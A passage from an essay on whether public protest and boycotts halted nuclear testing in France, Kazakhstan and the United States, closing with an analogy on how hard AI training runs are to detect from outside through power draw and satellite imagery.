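France disobeyed the Court's order, then stopped open-air testing about 15 months later. The official reason was that its weapons programme had reached the right stage to move underground. But France had tested underground in the Sahara as early as 1961, so it already knew the basic technique, and a quarrel with two friendly governments gave it a reason to hurry. The pressure probably affected the date of the move, but it did not stop the programme. The lawsuit ended with the open-air tests, and France went on to carry out more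 than 130 underground tests in Polynesia, although the last series, in 1995–96, also caused an uproar.

China faced much less pressure than France. Nobody took it to court, and its citizens could not organise against the tests. It still gave up atmospheric tests, though not until 1980, and it continued testing underground until 1996. France might therefore have eventually given up atmospheric tests without the boycotts and the lawsuit. The protesters may have brought that decision forward by a few years, which would still have spared people in the Pacific some fallout.

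### The leak at Semipalatinsk

Some radioactivity still escaped into the air after open-air tests were banned. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Joint Resolution No. 13* (2025) counts at least 32 accidents in which underground tests in Nevada vented radioactive material, or about 4 per cent of the 828 underground tests there. In the worst-known case, a 1970 test called Baneberry spread radioactivity across a wide area of the western United States and exposed 86 workers to high levels of radiation. The AEC stopped testing for about six months, improved how it sealed the shafts, and then resumed.

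The Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, was the worst offender "by far" for venting, according to Arms Control Wonk. The Soviet Union had also carried out more than 100 atmospheric tests there before 1963, so people living nearby had decades of illness to connect with the site, although secrecy made the connection hard to prove.

In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground tests at Semipalatinsk. The Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was due to read his work on live television, instead talked about the leak and invited viewers to a meeting in Alma-Ata, then the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan. Thousands came and founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named in solidarity with protesters at the American site. The movement says it collected more than a million signatures. It wanted the government to close Semipalatinsk, and better-sealed shafts would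 not have satisfied it.

The Soviet government held seven tests at Semipalatinsk in 1989, far fewer than it is usually said to have planned. The test on 19 October was the site's last. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991, days after the failed coup in Moscow.

This is probably the clearest case of protest stopping underground tests at a particular place. Khrushchev had been able to ignore public opinion in 1961, but by 1989 Soviet citizens could hold rallies and vote in contested elections, and Kazakh politicians could gain by defying Moscow. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was also sympathetic. He had already suspended all tests from 1985 to 1987 in the hope that the United States would do the same.

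The Kazakh protests are an exception to the rule that people ignore underground tests, but they fit the reasoning behind it, since they began when radioactivity escaped. The Soviet government then moved its testing, which also looks like a familiar response. It carried out one more underground test in October 1990, at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, far from the Kazakh voters who had objected, and declared a moratorium in October 1991.

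### The American halt of 1992

The American moratorium is a harder case for the third view because no leak prompted it. The United States carried out its last test on 23 September 1992. Within days Congress passed a spending bill that suspended testing for nine months, allowed at most 15 tests after that, and required testing to end by September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked the restrictions but signed the bill, which also paid for projects he wanted.

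Nevada politicians who argue for the same policy disagree about why nuclear testing ended. The state legislature's resolution says the era of testing ended "after sustained advocacy by Nevadans". A letter from Nevada's congressional delegation (2025) says it ended for "one clear reason", which was that scientists had proved tests unnecessary.

The delegation's version does not fit the dates, because the programme that now checks American warheads without exploding them took shape after the moratorium. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* traces the present policy on readiness to test to a directive that President Clinton signed in 1993. In 1992 many weapons scientists still wanted to test, which is partly why Congress allowed for up to 15 more tests.

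The legislature's version is more plausible, but advocacy alone can't be the explanation either. Protesters had gathered in large numbers at the Nevada site for a decade without stopping the tests. By 1992 the Soviet Union had stopped testing and then dissolved, and France had announced a pause that April. Most Americans in the 1950s had favoured a halt if the other side stopped too. That condition was now met, and disarmament groups with allies in Congress were ready to use the opportunity.

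Radiation was part of the background to the 1992 law. In 1990 Congress acknowledged that people living downwind of the Nevada site ("downwinders") had received significant doses, and it set up a compensation scheme. But these people were mostly victims of open-air tests that had ended nearly 30 years earlier, and paying them did not require an end to underground testing. The 1992 law is therefore an exception to the third view. It shows that a fairly small, organised campaign could restrict underground testing without much public attention when the military case had weakened.

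### From "system tests" to "low-yield tests"

President Trump's announcement in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing gave the public a chance to defend a moratorium that has lasted for more than 30 years. At first it was unclear what he meant. Four days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any test, said the plan covered "system tests", which check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion, Fortune (2025) reported. But Trump had been talking about something else. In remarks quoted by TWZ, he complained that Russia and China "test way under underground where people don't know exactly what's happening" and added that "we're gonna test also".

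Wright also told people in places such as Nevada not to expect a mushroom cloud, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump's nuclear test plan won't include explosions, Energy Secretary confirms*. The reassurance was odd because a properly contained underground nuclear explosion doesn't produce a mushroom cloud either. It makes more sense as a response to people's memories of testing.

On 17 February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests to match the secret ones it accused China and Russia of conducting (AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026)). He gave no date and said that Trump would decide. SpaceWar reported that China called the accusation "outright lies" and a pretext.

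The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* quotes an internal planning document from the same month. In it, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, says it intends to "execute the President's directive" on testing before the end of 2028. The Congressional Research Service says the United States could resume testing 24 to 36 months after a president decides to. If the decision dates from October 2025, testing could resume between October 2027 and October 2028, so the agency's date would leave enough time for a full underground explosion. But the directive is so vague that the agency might be able to satisfy it with experiments that involve no nuclear explosion.

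The administration has kept both nuclear testing and arms control open as options. In August, Yeaw defended preparations for explosive tests while talking about future arms control (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). On 30 September, the NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect other countries' small tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites. As of late November 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing.

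### Nevada prepared early

Opponents in Nevada had organised before Trump's announcement. In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington group, noticed that a former national security adviser and Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, were calling for tests or for readiness to hold them. Its poll found that 73 per cent of Nevadans opposed resuming tests, but few knew that anyone was considering it. According to its own account, *Nevadans Against Nuclear Weapons Testing*, NTI put up billboards, canvassed door to door, and built a coalition of business leaders, environmental groups, veterans and downwinders. The casinos' trade association and the Las Vegas Chamber of Commerce testified on its side.

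In May 2025 Nevada's legislature unanimously passed the resolution asking Washington to keep the moratorium. Nevada is a good place for such a campaign because it is a swing state and the only state equipped to host the tests. A president would risk more by angering Nevadans than by angering the same number of people in a safe state.

The state's two senators and three of its four House members wrote to the administration on 3 November 2025 to demand that it withdraw the order. All five were Democrats, so the agreement between the parties that had held in the legislature partly broke down after a Republican president's announcement. Members of Congress also introduced bills to prevent explosive tests without congressional approval, KTVN reported. According to *ICYMI*, from Senator Jacky Rosen's office, several of Trump's nominees, including the head of the NNSA, had promised her at their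 confirmation hearings that they would not resume testing, which gave her another way to apply pressure.

In Utah, where fallout from the open-air tests had drifted, talk of new tests brought back memories of the old ones. FOX 13's *St. George community concerned with President Trump's remarks on restarting nuclear weapon testing* reported that old fears had returned in the town, where residents had sheltered indoors from the Harry test in 1953. A physicians' group recalled that one member's father had made his children wear rubber boots after rain and drink less milk because of strontium-90 (UPHE's *The threat of resuming nuclear testing* (2025)). Arizona Public Radio's *Trump's order to resume nuclear testing is 'a slap in the face'* (2025) reported anger among radiation victims.

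Many of these people had faced talk of renewed testing before. When officials in Trump's first administration discussed resuming tests in 2020, the playwright Mary Dickson, a longtime advocate for downwinders, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) that she had burst into tears. Downwinders spoke out again in 2024 over Project 2025. They respond quickly and are hard for politicians to dismiss, but they are a regional group, and those who remember the clouds are now old.

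Street protest has been a smaller part of the opposition than letters, bills and resolutions. Peace activists have walked the 65 miles from Las Vegas to the test site every year since 1982. The National Wildlife Federation's *Nuclear Testing* describes a recent walk by several dozen people.

### What the polls found

More Americans opposed the announcement than supported it, and the gap widened over the following weeks. On 30 October 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 3,235 adults about the military resuming nuclear weapons tests, and found 34 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. Over the next few days YouGov and the *Economist* surveyed 1,656 people and found 33 per cent in favour and 48 per cent against. By 20–23 November, according to YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025), 29 per cent were in favour and 53 per cent against. The share strongly opposed had risen from 30 per cent the day after the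 announcement to 38 per cent.

Still, the moratorium looked more popular before a president attacked it. A national survey by CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that overwhelming majorities in both parties wanted to continue it. The questions differ, so we can't treat the change as a measured fall in support. Some people may have taken "testing" to mean missile flights or laboratory work. But party loyalty probably matters too. In the *Economist* survey, Republicans approved of Trump's handling of nuclear weapons by 70 per cent to 9, and Democrats disapproved by 81 to 6.

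None of these surveys measured how much nuclear testing mattered to respondents compared with other issues. The *Economist* survey took place during a government shutdown, which 36 per cent of respondents said was affecting them a great deal or somewhat, and few would probably have ranked nuclear tests above that. The moratorium gets even less attention when it holds than when it is threatened. On 14 January 2026 the world completed its longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945. Spaulding (2026), in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, expected the date to "go unnoticed by most".

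### Does opposition still turn on fallout?

Fallout is plainly still the main argument for the downwinders, but elsewhere it is now one of several. Of the 14 clauses that give reasons or background in the Nevada resolution, four concern radiation: the venting accidents, claims for compensation, illness and contaminated groundwater. In another three, the legislators say that the country has no technical need to test or that testing would encourage its rivals. One clause concerns earthquakes. Past underground tests shook Las Vegas with tremors of up to 5.7 on the Richter scale, and the legislators worried about buildings, tourism and property. An underground test can cause this local harm even if no radioactivity escapes, which helps explain why casinos joined the campaign.

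National arms-control groups say much less about fallout. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) warns that new tests would speed up the arms race and could destroy the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. This argument applies to an underground test whether or not it leaks. Arguments of this kind failed to hold most people's attention after 1963.

The congressional letter warns both of an arms race and that "every breath of air, every drop of water, and every inch of soil" in the country would suffer. The second fear would be fair if open-air testing resumed, but it greatly exaggerates the risk from the kind of small, well-sealed explosion Yeaw seemed to have in mind.

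The exaggeration could hurt the campaigners. If the government carried out a low-yield test and monitors found nothing in the air, many people who had worried about fallout might decide the critics were wrong and lose interest. Those who objected because of the arms race would still object, but probably fewer of them are willing to change their vote. A leak would have the opposite effect, and far more people now live near the site. Clark County and the five nearby rural counties had about 57,000 residents when the government chose it and have more than 2.3 million now.

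The public would also need to find out about a leak. In Osaka in 1954, an independent scientist could take a radiation meter to the fish market. People near the Nevada site would depend more on official monitoring, at least for small releases. Outside oversight of the site is already limited. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*, reports that a safety board's chair complained to Congress that summer of being refused unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous activities.

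## Whether outrage punished France in 1995–96

The United States has not broken its moratorium on nuclear explosions, so nobody knows what consequences it would face if it did. France broke its own moratorium in September 1995 and exploded six of the eight bombs it had planned. It gave nearly three months' notice, so detection and blame were never in doubt, and the tests drew attention and protests across the Pacific, in Japan and in much of Europe. The case therefore mainly tests whether public anger could hurt a government, and whether that harm changed the government's decisions.

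### From the announcement to the last shot

On 13 June 1995, four weeks after becoming president, Jacques Chirac announced that France would carry out eight underground tests in French Polynesia between September and the following May. His Socialist predecessor, François Mitterrand, had suspended testing in April 1992, and Chirac had opposed the pause. He said in a debate before the election that he had yet to meet a competent scientist who believed tests could already be simulated, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France's Finger on Button To Resume Nuclear Testing*.

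Chirac's main reason for resuming tests was to prepare for simulation. The Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995) reported him saying that France's civilian and military experts had unanimously told him they needed a last series before they could replace live tests with laboratory work. He also promised that France would sign the full test ban in 1996, so the series had an end date from the start, regardless of public reaction.

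*Défense nucléaire, espace et services communs* (Faure, 1995), a report for the French Senate's defence committee, lists three purposes for the shots. One shot would complete the approval of the TN75, a new warhead for submarine missiles. Others would prove "robust" designs, which should still work as their materials aged or manufacturing methods changed. Most of the shots, though, were physics experiments to calibrate the simulations. Faure insisted that France was not designing new weapons, but the French physicist Harry Bernas, in *Hope in Pandora's Box* (1995), described the simulation programme as a way to design new arms while complying with the treaty.

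It is debatable whether France broke a rule. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, had extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers had agreed to show "utmost restraint" over testing until the full ban took effect. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the test-ban negotiations, reports that Japan's government called France's decision to resume testing a betrayal of trust. Faure pointed out that the May conference had dropped a proposed promise to prolong the moratorium, and he argued that a short final series counted as restraint. The protesters were therefore trying to enforce a voluntary moratorium and a vague promise.

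The largest protest relative to population took place in Tahiti. Hinman (1995) reported in *Opposition mounts to French nuclear tests* that more than 15,000 people marched in Papeete, the capital, on 29 June, and that France flew in 200 riot police. French Polynesia had about 220,000 inhabitants, so roughly one in 15 took part. Many of the marchers also wanted independence from France, and the campaign's best-known leader, Oscar Temaru, treated independence and an end to testing as a single demand.

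The environmental group Greenpeace drew television coverage to France's planned nuclear tests. French agents had sunk its ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, killing a photographer. In July 1995, almost exactly ten years later, French commandos boarded the ship's successor near the test site at Mururoa Atoll, and broadcasters around the world showed the footage. Dejevsky (1995) argued in *How France lost the battle of Mururoa Atoll* that the anniversary of the sinking and the 50th anniversary of Hiroshima on 6 August kept the tests in the news. Some Tahitian campaigners disliked the coverage of Greenpeace because it made the islands look uninhabited.

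Australia's government at first played down the announcement and stressed Chirac's promise to sign the treaty. It stepped up its protests after its approval ratings plunged, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *French Wallets Take Hit in Protests Over Nuclear Tests*. On 1 August it shut the French company Dassault out of the competition for a jet contract, and France recalled its ambassador. Australian voters thus put pressure on Chirac through ministers who feared losing their support.

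New Zealand went back to the International Court of Justice, which had closed its earlier case in 1974 because France had promised to end atmospheric tests. Australia supported New Zealand's request. On 22 September 1995 the Court dismissed the request by 12 votes to three because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

By then France had already exploded the first bomb of the series, on 5 September local time. The next day protesters occupied the runway of Tahiti's international airport, some threw rocks and petrol bombs, and a fire damaged the terminal. Accounts differ about who started it. France exploded a second bomb at the start of October and four more by 27 January 1996. The last was the largest, at 120 kilotons. Two days later Chirac announced on television that French testing was over for good.

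### The wine boycott

French wine was an easy target for shoppers because they knew where it came from and most shops that sold it also stocked Italian or Australian bottles. Within weeks newspapers were printing figures for the damage, mostly from people with a stake in how large it appeared. The Los Angeles Times' *France's Resumption of Nuclear Testing Could Have Investment Impact* included one from Greenpeace. The British wine correspondent Anthony Rose collected others in *Forget the beaujolais, remember Mururoa* (1995) and, a week later, in *Chateau Mururoa* (1995).

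| Market | Effect on French wine | Who supplied the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | sales down 30% by July | Greenpeace, from unconfirmed reports | Los Angeles Times |
| Sweden | imports down 40% | Sweden's National Peace Council | Rose |
| Denmark | sales down 10% in July | French Wine and Spirits Association | Rose |
| Britain | no discernible effect | the head of drinks at Sainsbury's, a supermarket chain | Rose |
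| All export markets | down less than 1% | French wine and spirit exporters' federation | Rose |

These figures could all be roughly right. If a country takes 2 per cent of France's exports and cuts its purchases by 40 per cent, total exports fall by only 0.8 per cent. The boycott was strongest in fairly small markets and weak in Britain, which Rose called France's most valued market. Even so, 1 per cent of a trade worth 35 billion francs a year was more than £40 million.

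A fall in sales also doesn't prove that the boycott caused it, because growers would have lost some customers in the autumn of 1995 anyway. The strong franc had already made French wine more expensive in countries with weaker currencies, and drinkers were switching to wines from newer producers. In Britain, the French share had dropped from more than four bottles in ten to three in ten over the previous six years.

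Bentzen and Smith (2002), in *French Nuclear Testings and Consumption of French Wine in Denmark*, tried to separate these influences by estimating the long-run trends in monthly Danish imports of red and white wine. A temporary boycott should appear as a dip below the trend, and a permanent loss of customers as a change in the trend itself. They found signs of a temporary boycott in late 1995 and early 1996, and possibly a minor permanent loss for French red wine.

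This result is the best evidence on the trade effects. It suggests that Danes did boycott French wine, as they said they were doing, but mostly went back to it once the tests stopped. Jérôme Quiot, president of the wine and spirits association, had feared that buyers would stay away for longer. Denmark's boycott was among the strongest, so the effect in most of Europe was probably smaller.

Later assessments also suggest the overall damage was slight. According to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits*, France remained the world's leading tourist destination in 1995, and almost the only economic cost was a dip in sales of well-known wines in Japan and northern Europe. In November Faure told the Senate that the boycotts had fortunately had little success, though he was defending the tests. Johnson, a former Greenpeace campaigner, thought the effect on trade in Australasia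 was significant.

The losses fell on people with no say over the tests. Chapoutier, a Rhône wine firm, lost orders worth 1.4 million francs (about £190,000). James Herrick, an Englishman growing grapes in the Languedoc, lost orders worth £200,000 from Australia and New Zealand. Greenpeace declined to support a wine boycott for this reason, since most French people also opposed the tests. Its leaders suggested targeting state-owned companies such as Renault and Air France, which would at least have brought the losses closer to the government.

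The boycott could have worked through the growers only if they had demanded that Chirac cancel the tests. A few objected. Paul and Annie Favier, who had a small estate in Roussillon, sympathised with the boycott but did not expect it to succeed, because most growers' organisations supported Chirac. The cooperative cellars of Hérault planned to claim compensation from the French state for lost orders. Claude Taittinger, the champagne producer, expected to suffer until the tests were over. His complaint that France had announced them in June but begun them only in September was an argument for testing sooner and finishing quickly.

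The protests also made some French people angry at the protesters. A British peace coalition made an advertisement in which a marksman aims at a Chirac lookalike and shoots the wine bottle in front of him. Wine growers in the Languedoc wrongly believed it had been shown all over British television, and their leader accused Britain of provocative propaganda. In *Boycott hits French where it hurts*, Dejevsky (1995) found that some people in Paris were ashamed of their government, but many others blamed foreigners.

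The oil company Shell had given way to similar pressure that same June, dropping its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old North Sea oil platform, after a consumer boycott in Germany and a fall of more than 6 per cent in the shares of its main parent company. Sylvain Massot, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thought France was much harder to boycott because shoppers would have to avoid many companies and products. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that most shoppers did not know a French company owned HP Sauce. Backing down could also have raised doubts about France's ability to deter an attack, a concern Shell did not have. Companies train the largest AI models, so Shell may be a better guide than France to how they would respond to a boycott.

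The biggest commercial penalty may have come from the Australian government, which barred Dassault from bidding for a contract reportedly worth about $370 million, several times the exporters' estimate of the damage to wine sales. But Dassault might have lost the competition anyway.

In 2003 many Americans boycotted French wine for the opposite reason, because France would not support the invasion of Iraq. France stayed out of the war despite the boycott. In *The Military Action in Iraq 2003*, Bentzen and Smith (2007) estimated the loss at about $120 million and thought it might have been only temporary.

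### Polls, marches and lost friends

The French public disliked the tests more than Chirac had expected. Dejevsky (1995), in *Chirac hints at cut to nuclear test programme*, cited an early September poll in which 63 per cent opposed them. Most voters still wanted to keep the nuclear deterrent, however. In October Green Left, an Australian socialist weekly, reported that Chirac's approval rating had dropped from 58 to 32 per cent since his election. The tests can't explain all of that fall, because his government had also raised value-added tax in August.

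Far fewer people protested. The Independent described a poor turnout at a march in Paris on a hot Sunday in August, although 60 per cent of the public disagreed with the president. About 10,000 people protested across France the day after the first test, and at least 60,000 did so on 30 September. Even 60,000 was only about one French person in a thousand, compared with one in 15 at the June march in Papeete. Feelings were strongest in French Polynesia, which had very few of France's votes.

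Chirac could also wait out the outrage, because French presidents then served seven years and he would not face the voters again until 2002. The Socialist Party opposed resuming the tests but not the nuclear deterrent itself, and a few of its best-known members defended the tests. In an August interview, Green Left's *French people say no to nuclear tests* (1995), Pierre Rousset, a leading French campaigner, acknowledged that the movement might not be able to block them. If it could not, he wanted it to make Chirac's victory a Pyrrhic one by reviving mass opposition to nuclear weapons in France.

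Anger abroad moved some governments much more than others. More than 90 per cent of Germans opposed the tests, according to The Christian Science Monitor. But Chancellor Helmut Kohl, who had a close alliance with France to protect, said little in public, and French officials were grateful, Yost (1996) reported in *France's Nuclear Dilemmas*. Britain's government was also quiet. But the prime ministers of Austria, Finland and Sweden criticised the tests at a European summit in June, and most other EU leaders condemned the first explosion in September.

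On 12 December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that "strongly deplores all current nuclear testing", by 85 votes to 18 with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *90th Plenary Meeting of General Assembly*. Ten of the 15 EU members voted at the UN for a halt. France exploded its fifth bomb 15 days after the resolution passed.

The uproar also undermined a French offer to its EU partners. During the protests, Chirac and his prime minister, Alain Juppé, suggested that France's nuclear weapons might help defend them. Many Europeans saw this as an attempt to make them share the blame for the tests, and few showed any interest. Yost writes that the reaction baffled French officials, because both men had said much the same thing earlier in the year without controversy. The offer might have failed anyway, since a similar one from Mitterrand in 1992 had produced no result.

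Dominique Moïsi of the French Institute for International Relations thought that the tests had mainly hurt France's reputation, making it look arrogant and isolating it at an important moment for Europe. Some of this damage was easy to repair. The White House's *France Conducts Its Last Nuclear Test* (1996) welcomed Chirac's announcement that testing was over the same day he made it. He then flew to Washington for a state visit, and The Irish Times' *Chirac goes to US wearing disarmament hat* described his new-found credentials as a campaigner for disarmament. But New Zealand, which was near the tests and had been a target of the 1985 bombing, said that relations would take decades to rebuild.

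### Why France stopped at six

Time's short chronology of Chirac's career says he ended the tests ahead of schedule "after fierce condemnation at home and abroad", which suggests that the condemnation was the cause. Chirac said the tests had done their job and given France a reliable and modern defence. The French atomic energy commission (CEA) still takes this view in *La signature du TICE par la France* (2026), which calls the last series indispensable for the move to simulation.

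In a television interview just before the first explosion, Chirac said that eight tests was a maximum and that he would stop early if he had the data, "regardless of the opinions of whomever". Yost, writing while the series was under way, expected between six and eight tests. In November Faure told the Senate that there would be eight at most and probably fewer, and that they would finish several weeks before the 31 May deadline. A series of six was therefore well within what French officials had led people to expect.

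But they gave most of these hints after the protests had started. In June the newspapers reported that France planned eight tests, and Dejevsky thought the September interview was meant to soften criticism. When Chirac ended the series, he admitted that he had not been "unmoved" by public opinion, according to The Irish Times' *Relived Chirac says French N tests are over*. Until that evening, officials had left open the possibility of one more test. Dejevsky (1996), in *France calls a halt to nuclear test programme*, described Chirac as chastened and thought opposition within France had hurt him most.

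The timing makes it less likely that protest forced Chirac to stop. The largest French marches and the riots in Tahiti took place in September, when most of the tests were still to come. By early January, European Voice (1996) judged that he had withstood the outcry. If he had been giving in to protest, he would probably have stopped in October rather than after exploding the largest bomb of the series in January.

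Pressure may instead have sped up the tests. Eight tests spread evenly from 1 September to 31 May would have been about 39 days apart, with the sixth in mid-March. The six that France carried out were about 29 days apart on average. The original timetable may have left room for delays, but a government that wanted the bad publicity to end and still wanted the data would have had reason to hurry.

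Chirac had a further reason not to give in, or at least not to be seen giving in. Claude Cheysson, a former Socialist foreign minister, argued in July that deterrence depends on the president's resolve, which people would doubt if he yielded to foreign pressure. Even people who had opposed the tests in June could accept this argument once the protests had begun. Chirac's own words therefore can't settle why he stopped testing, since he would have claimed to have enough data whether or not the pressure had moved him.

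France more likely skipped the last two tests because it had enough data, though it may also have wanted to end the trouble. If protest deserves the credit for both, it prevented a quarter of a series that was going to finish within nine months. The engineers' test plan could show how much protest prevented. If the last two tests were spares in case an earlier one failed, protest probably prevented nothing.

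### What the protests did to the treaty

Campaigners had more success with a rule that governments were still negotiating. In the summer of 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers were arguing, mostly in private, about how large an explosion the full test ban should allow. The Pentagon wanted a limit of 500 tons of TNT equivalent, and French military experts reportedly wanted one between 100 and 300 tons. Some officials would have settled for "hydronuclear" experiments, which release nuclear energy equivalent to only a few pounds of TNT.

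On 10 August France told the negotiators in Geneva that it would accept a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small. President Clinton committed the United States to the same "zero yield" standard the next day. Britain followed in September, and China and Russia in the spring of 1996.

Johnson credits the protests with this breakthrough. The French announcement and reports of the Pentagon's demands had made the non-nuclear states far less willing to accept exceptions. American groups sent more than 35,000 letters and messages to the government in under two months, and 137 members of Congress signed letters asking for a complete ban. According to an American negotiator's memoirs, Chirac complained to an aide that nobody had warned him about the Hiroshima anniversary.

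Johnson was close to these events, as a former test-ban coordinator for Greenpeace who reported on the negotiations for campaign groups. The Acronym Institute, which she co-founded, gives much the same account, so the two accounts aren't independent. But people with other loyalties partly agree. Yost writes that international protests were "apparently partly responsible" for France's new position. Faure, who thought the protesters were wrong about nearly everything, told the Senate that the debate over the French tests had done much to make a real treaty possible. He also expected the zero option to reduce foreign criticism of the tests, which suggests why it might have appealed to Chirac.

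Clinton also had scientific advice. On 4 August his Energy Department had released a report by JASON, a group of prominent scientists who advise the government. It found that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep the stockpile safe. The report made it easier for him to overrule the Pentagon, and the letters gave him more reason to do so.

The concession also required less of France than it seemed to. Chirac could give up small tests in the future because he was about to carry out large ones, though his military still lost something. Yost points out that a limit of a few hundred tons might have meant keeping the Pacific test site or building another, perhaps in France itself. Once Chirac had accepted a limit of zero, France had no use for the site. In October 1995 France, Britain and the United States announced that they would sign the treaty making the South Pacific a nuclear-free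 zone.

It is harder to say whether the protests deterred later tests. France has not tested since, and it dismantled the Pacific site. But France had already promised before the first march that it would stop testing, and it had spent heavily on lasers and computers to make stopping possible. A future French president who wanted to test would have to withdraw from a treaty, find a new site and face any public reaction. The first two obstacles would probably matter more than the third. France's experience did not deter India and Pakistan, which both tested in May 1998.

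### Why China got off lightly

China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May 1995, days after the nuclear powers had promised the utmost restraint. Johnson puts the yield at 85 to 110 kilotons, close to that of the biggest French test. China tested again in August and twice more in the summer of 1996, after France had finished. Delegates at a UN disarmament meeting responded to the May test with what Johnson calls "ritualistic expressions of regret". Faure complained, with some justice, that China's tests had provoked far less reaction than France's.

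Official bodies treated France and China fairly evenly, and the difference in response came mainly from ordinary people. Australia's Senate voted unanimously to condemn both countries, and the General Assembly's resolution named neither. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *To Comprehensively Ban Nuclear Weapons Testing*, a resolution by members of parliaments around the world, regretted both countries' tests by name. Japan also froze most of its grants to China, although these were a small part of its aid and the much larger loans continued.

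One reason is that China had never joined the moratorium. Charles Millon, France's defence minister, protested that Mitterrand had carried out 86 tests and said he could not understand the fuss over six or eight. The difference may be that Mitterrand's France before 1992 and China in 1995 were continuing a familiar practice, whereas Chirac restarted one that people thought had ended. Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister, made a similar point, saying that people had believed the nuclear age was winding down and the French decision opened it up again.

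France was also testing in a territory it had colonised, thousands of miles from Paris, and protesters constantly asked why it didn't test at home. China tested in Xinjiang, where local people had grievances of their own but no Greenpeace ship could reach them. Five Greenpeace activists demonstrated in Beijing on 15 August, but the police arrested them at once, according to Peace Magazine. Shoppers couldn't easily punish China either, because it exported clothes and toys under other companies' names and had no product that people associated with it the way they associated wine with France.

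Fear of fallout added to the protests, even though the French tests were underground. Australian posters and newspapers often showed mushroom clouds, and some people concluded that the bombs would go off in the open air. An Australian official told The Christian Science Monitor that correcting this was awkward for the government because it would look as if it was arguing France's case. Other protesters had a more realistic fear, that the explosions would crack the atolls and let radioactive material leak into the sea. France said that it fired the bombs 600 to 1,200 metres down in hard basalt. The scale of the protest therefore shows that people can become very angry about underground tests, but some protesters thought they were opposing open-air tests, which France had stopped in 1974.

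## The case that AI training cannot draw the same attention

France gave nearly three months' notice of its 1995 tests, so people had time to organise and knew whom to blame. An AI developer can start a training run without telling anyone. The run causes no explosion and sends no fallout across borders, and the company may keep quiet until it has a product to sell. A sceptic can therefore argue that informal enforcement would break down much earlier for AI than it did for France, before anyone organised a boycott.

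Most American campaigners lost interest in nuclear tests after 1963, once the explosions moved underground. This supports the sceptical case, because AI training has been out of sight from the start.

### What a training run looks like from outside

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from one another, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about a month:

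- 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Newer chips are faster. If each did 2.5 times as many operations a second, 40,000 of them would finish in the same time.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. At that rate the 100,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts and use some 70,000 megawatt-hours over the month. A site that size is hard to hide, because analysts can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts in satellite images, recognising them mainly by their cooling equipment.

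But finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. A company could use the same 100,000 chips to answer customers' questions in May and train a model in June, without changing the roof, cooling fans or power line. Neighbours already object to many data centres, but mostly over electricity bills and water, which depend little on whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.

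Someone with a meter on a data centre's power supply could tell training from serving users. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a fairly steady rhythm. Serving users has no such rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated both kinds of work in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In their simulations, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

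Detecting the rhythm of AI training in a data centre's power use requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second. A monthly electricity bill or a photograph from the road would not show it. An outsider would need access to the company's power cable, whereas Yasushi Nishiwaki could test tuna for radioactivity in a public market. The detection result also comes from simulated power data, not from a working data centre.

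One could also try to identify training by the number of chips working on a single job for many days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as unlikely to work between countries, because a government that controls the whole data centre can make one big job look like many small ones.

Nuclear explosions can be ambiguous too, but they usually leave a trace on seismographs in other countries that scientists there can examine and argue about, whereas a training run leaves them nothing to examine.

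### Who would hear about it

Assigning blame is the easier part when a large company runs the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the 100,000 chips in the example are only one in 200 of the world's total, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

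It's harder to assign blame for what a finished model does than for fallout from a nuclear test. If thieves used a model to empty bank accounts, the victims might blame the thieves, the bank, or the company that sold access to the model. Few would ask how much computation went into training it.

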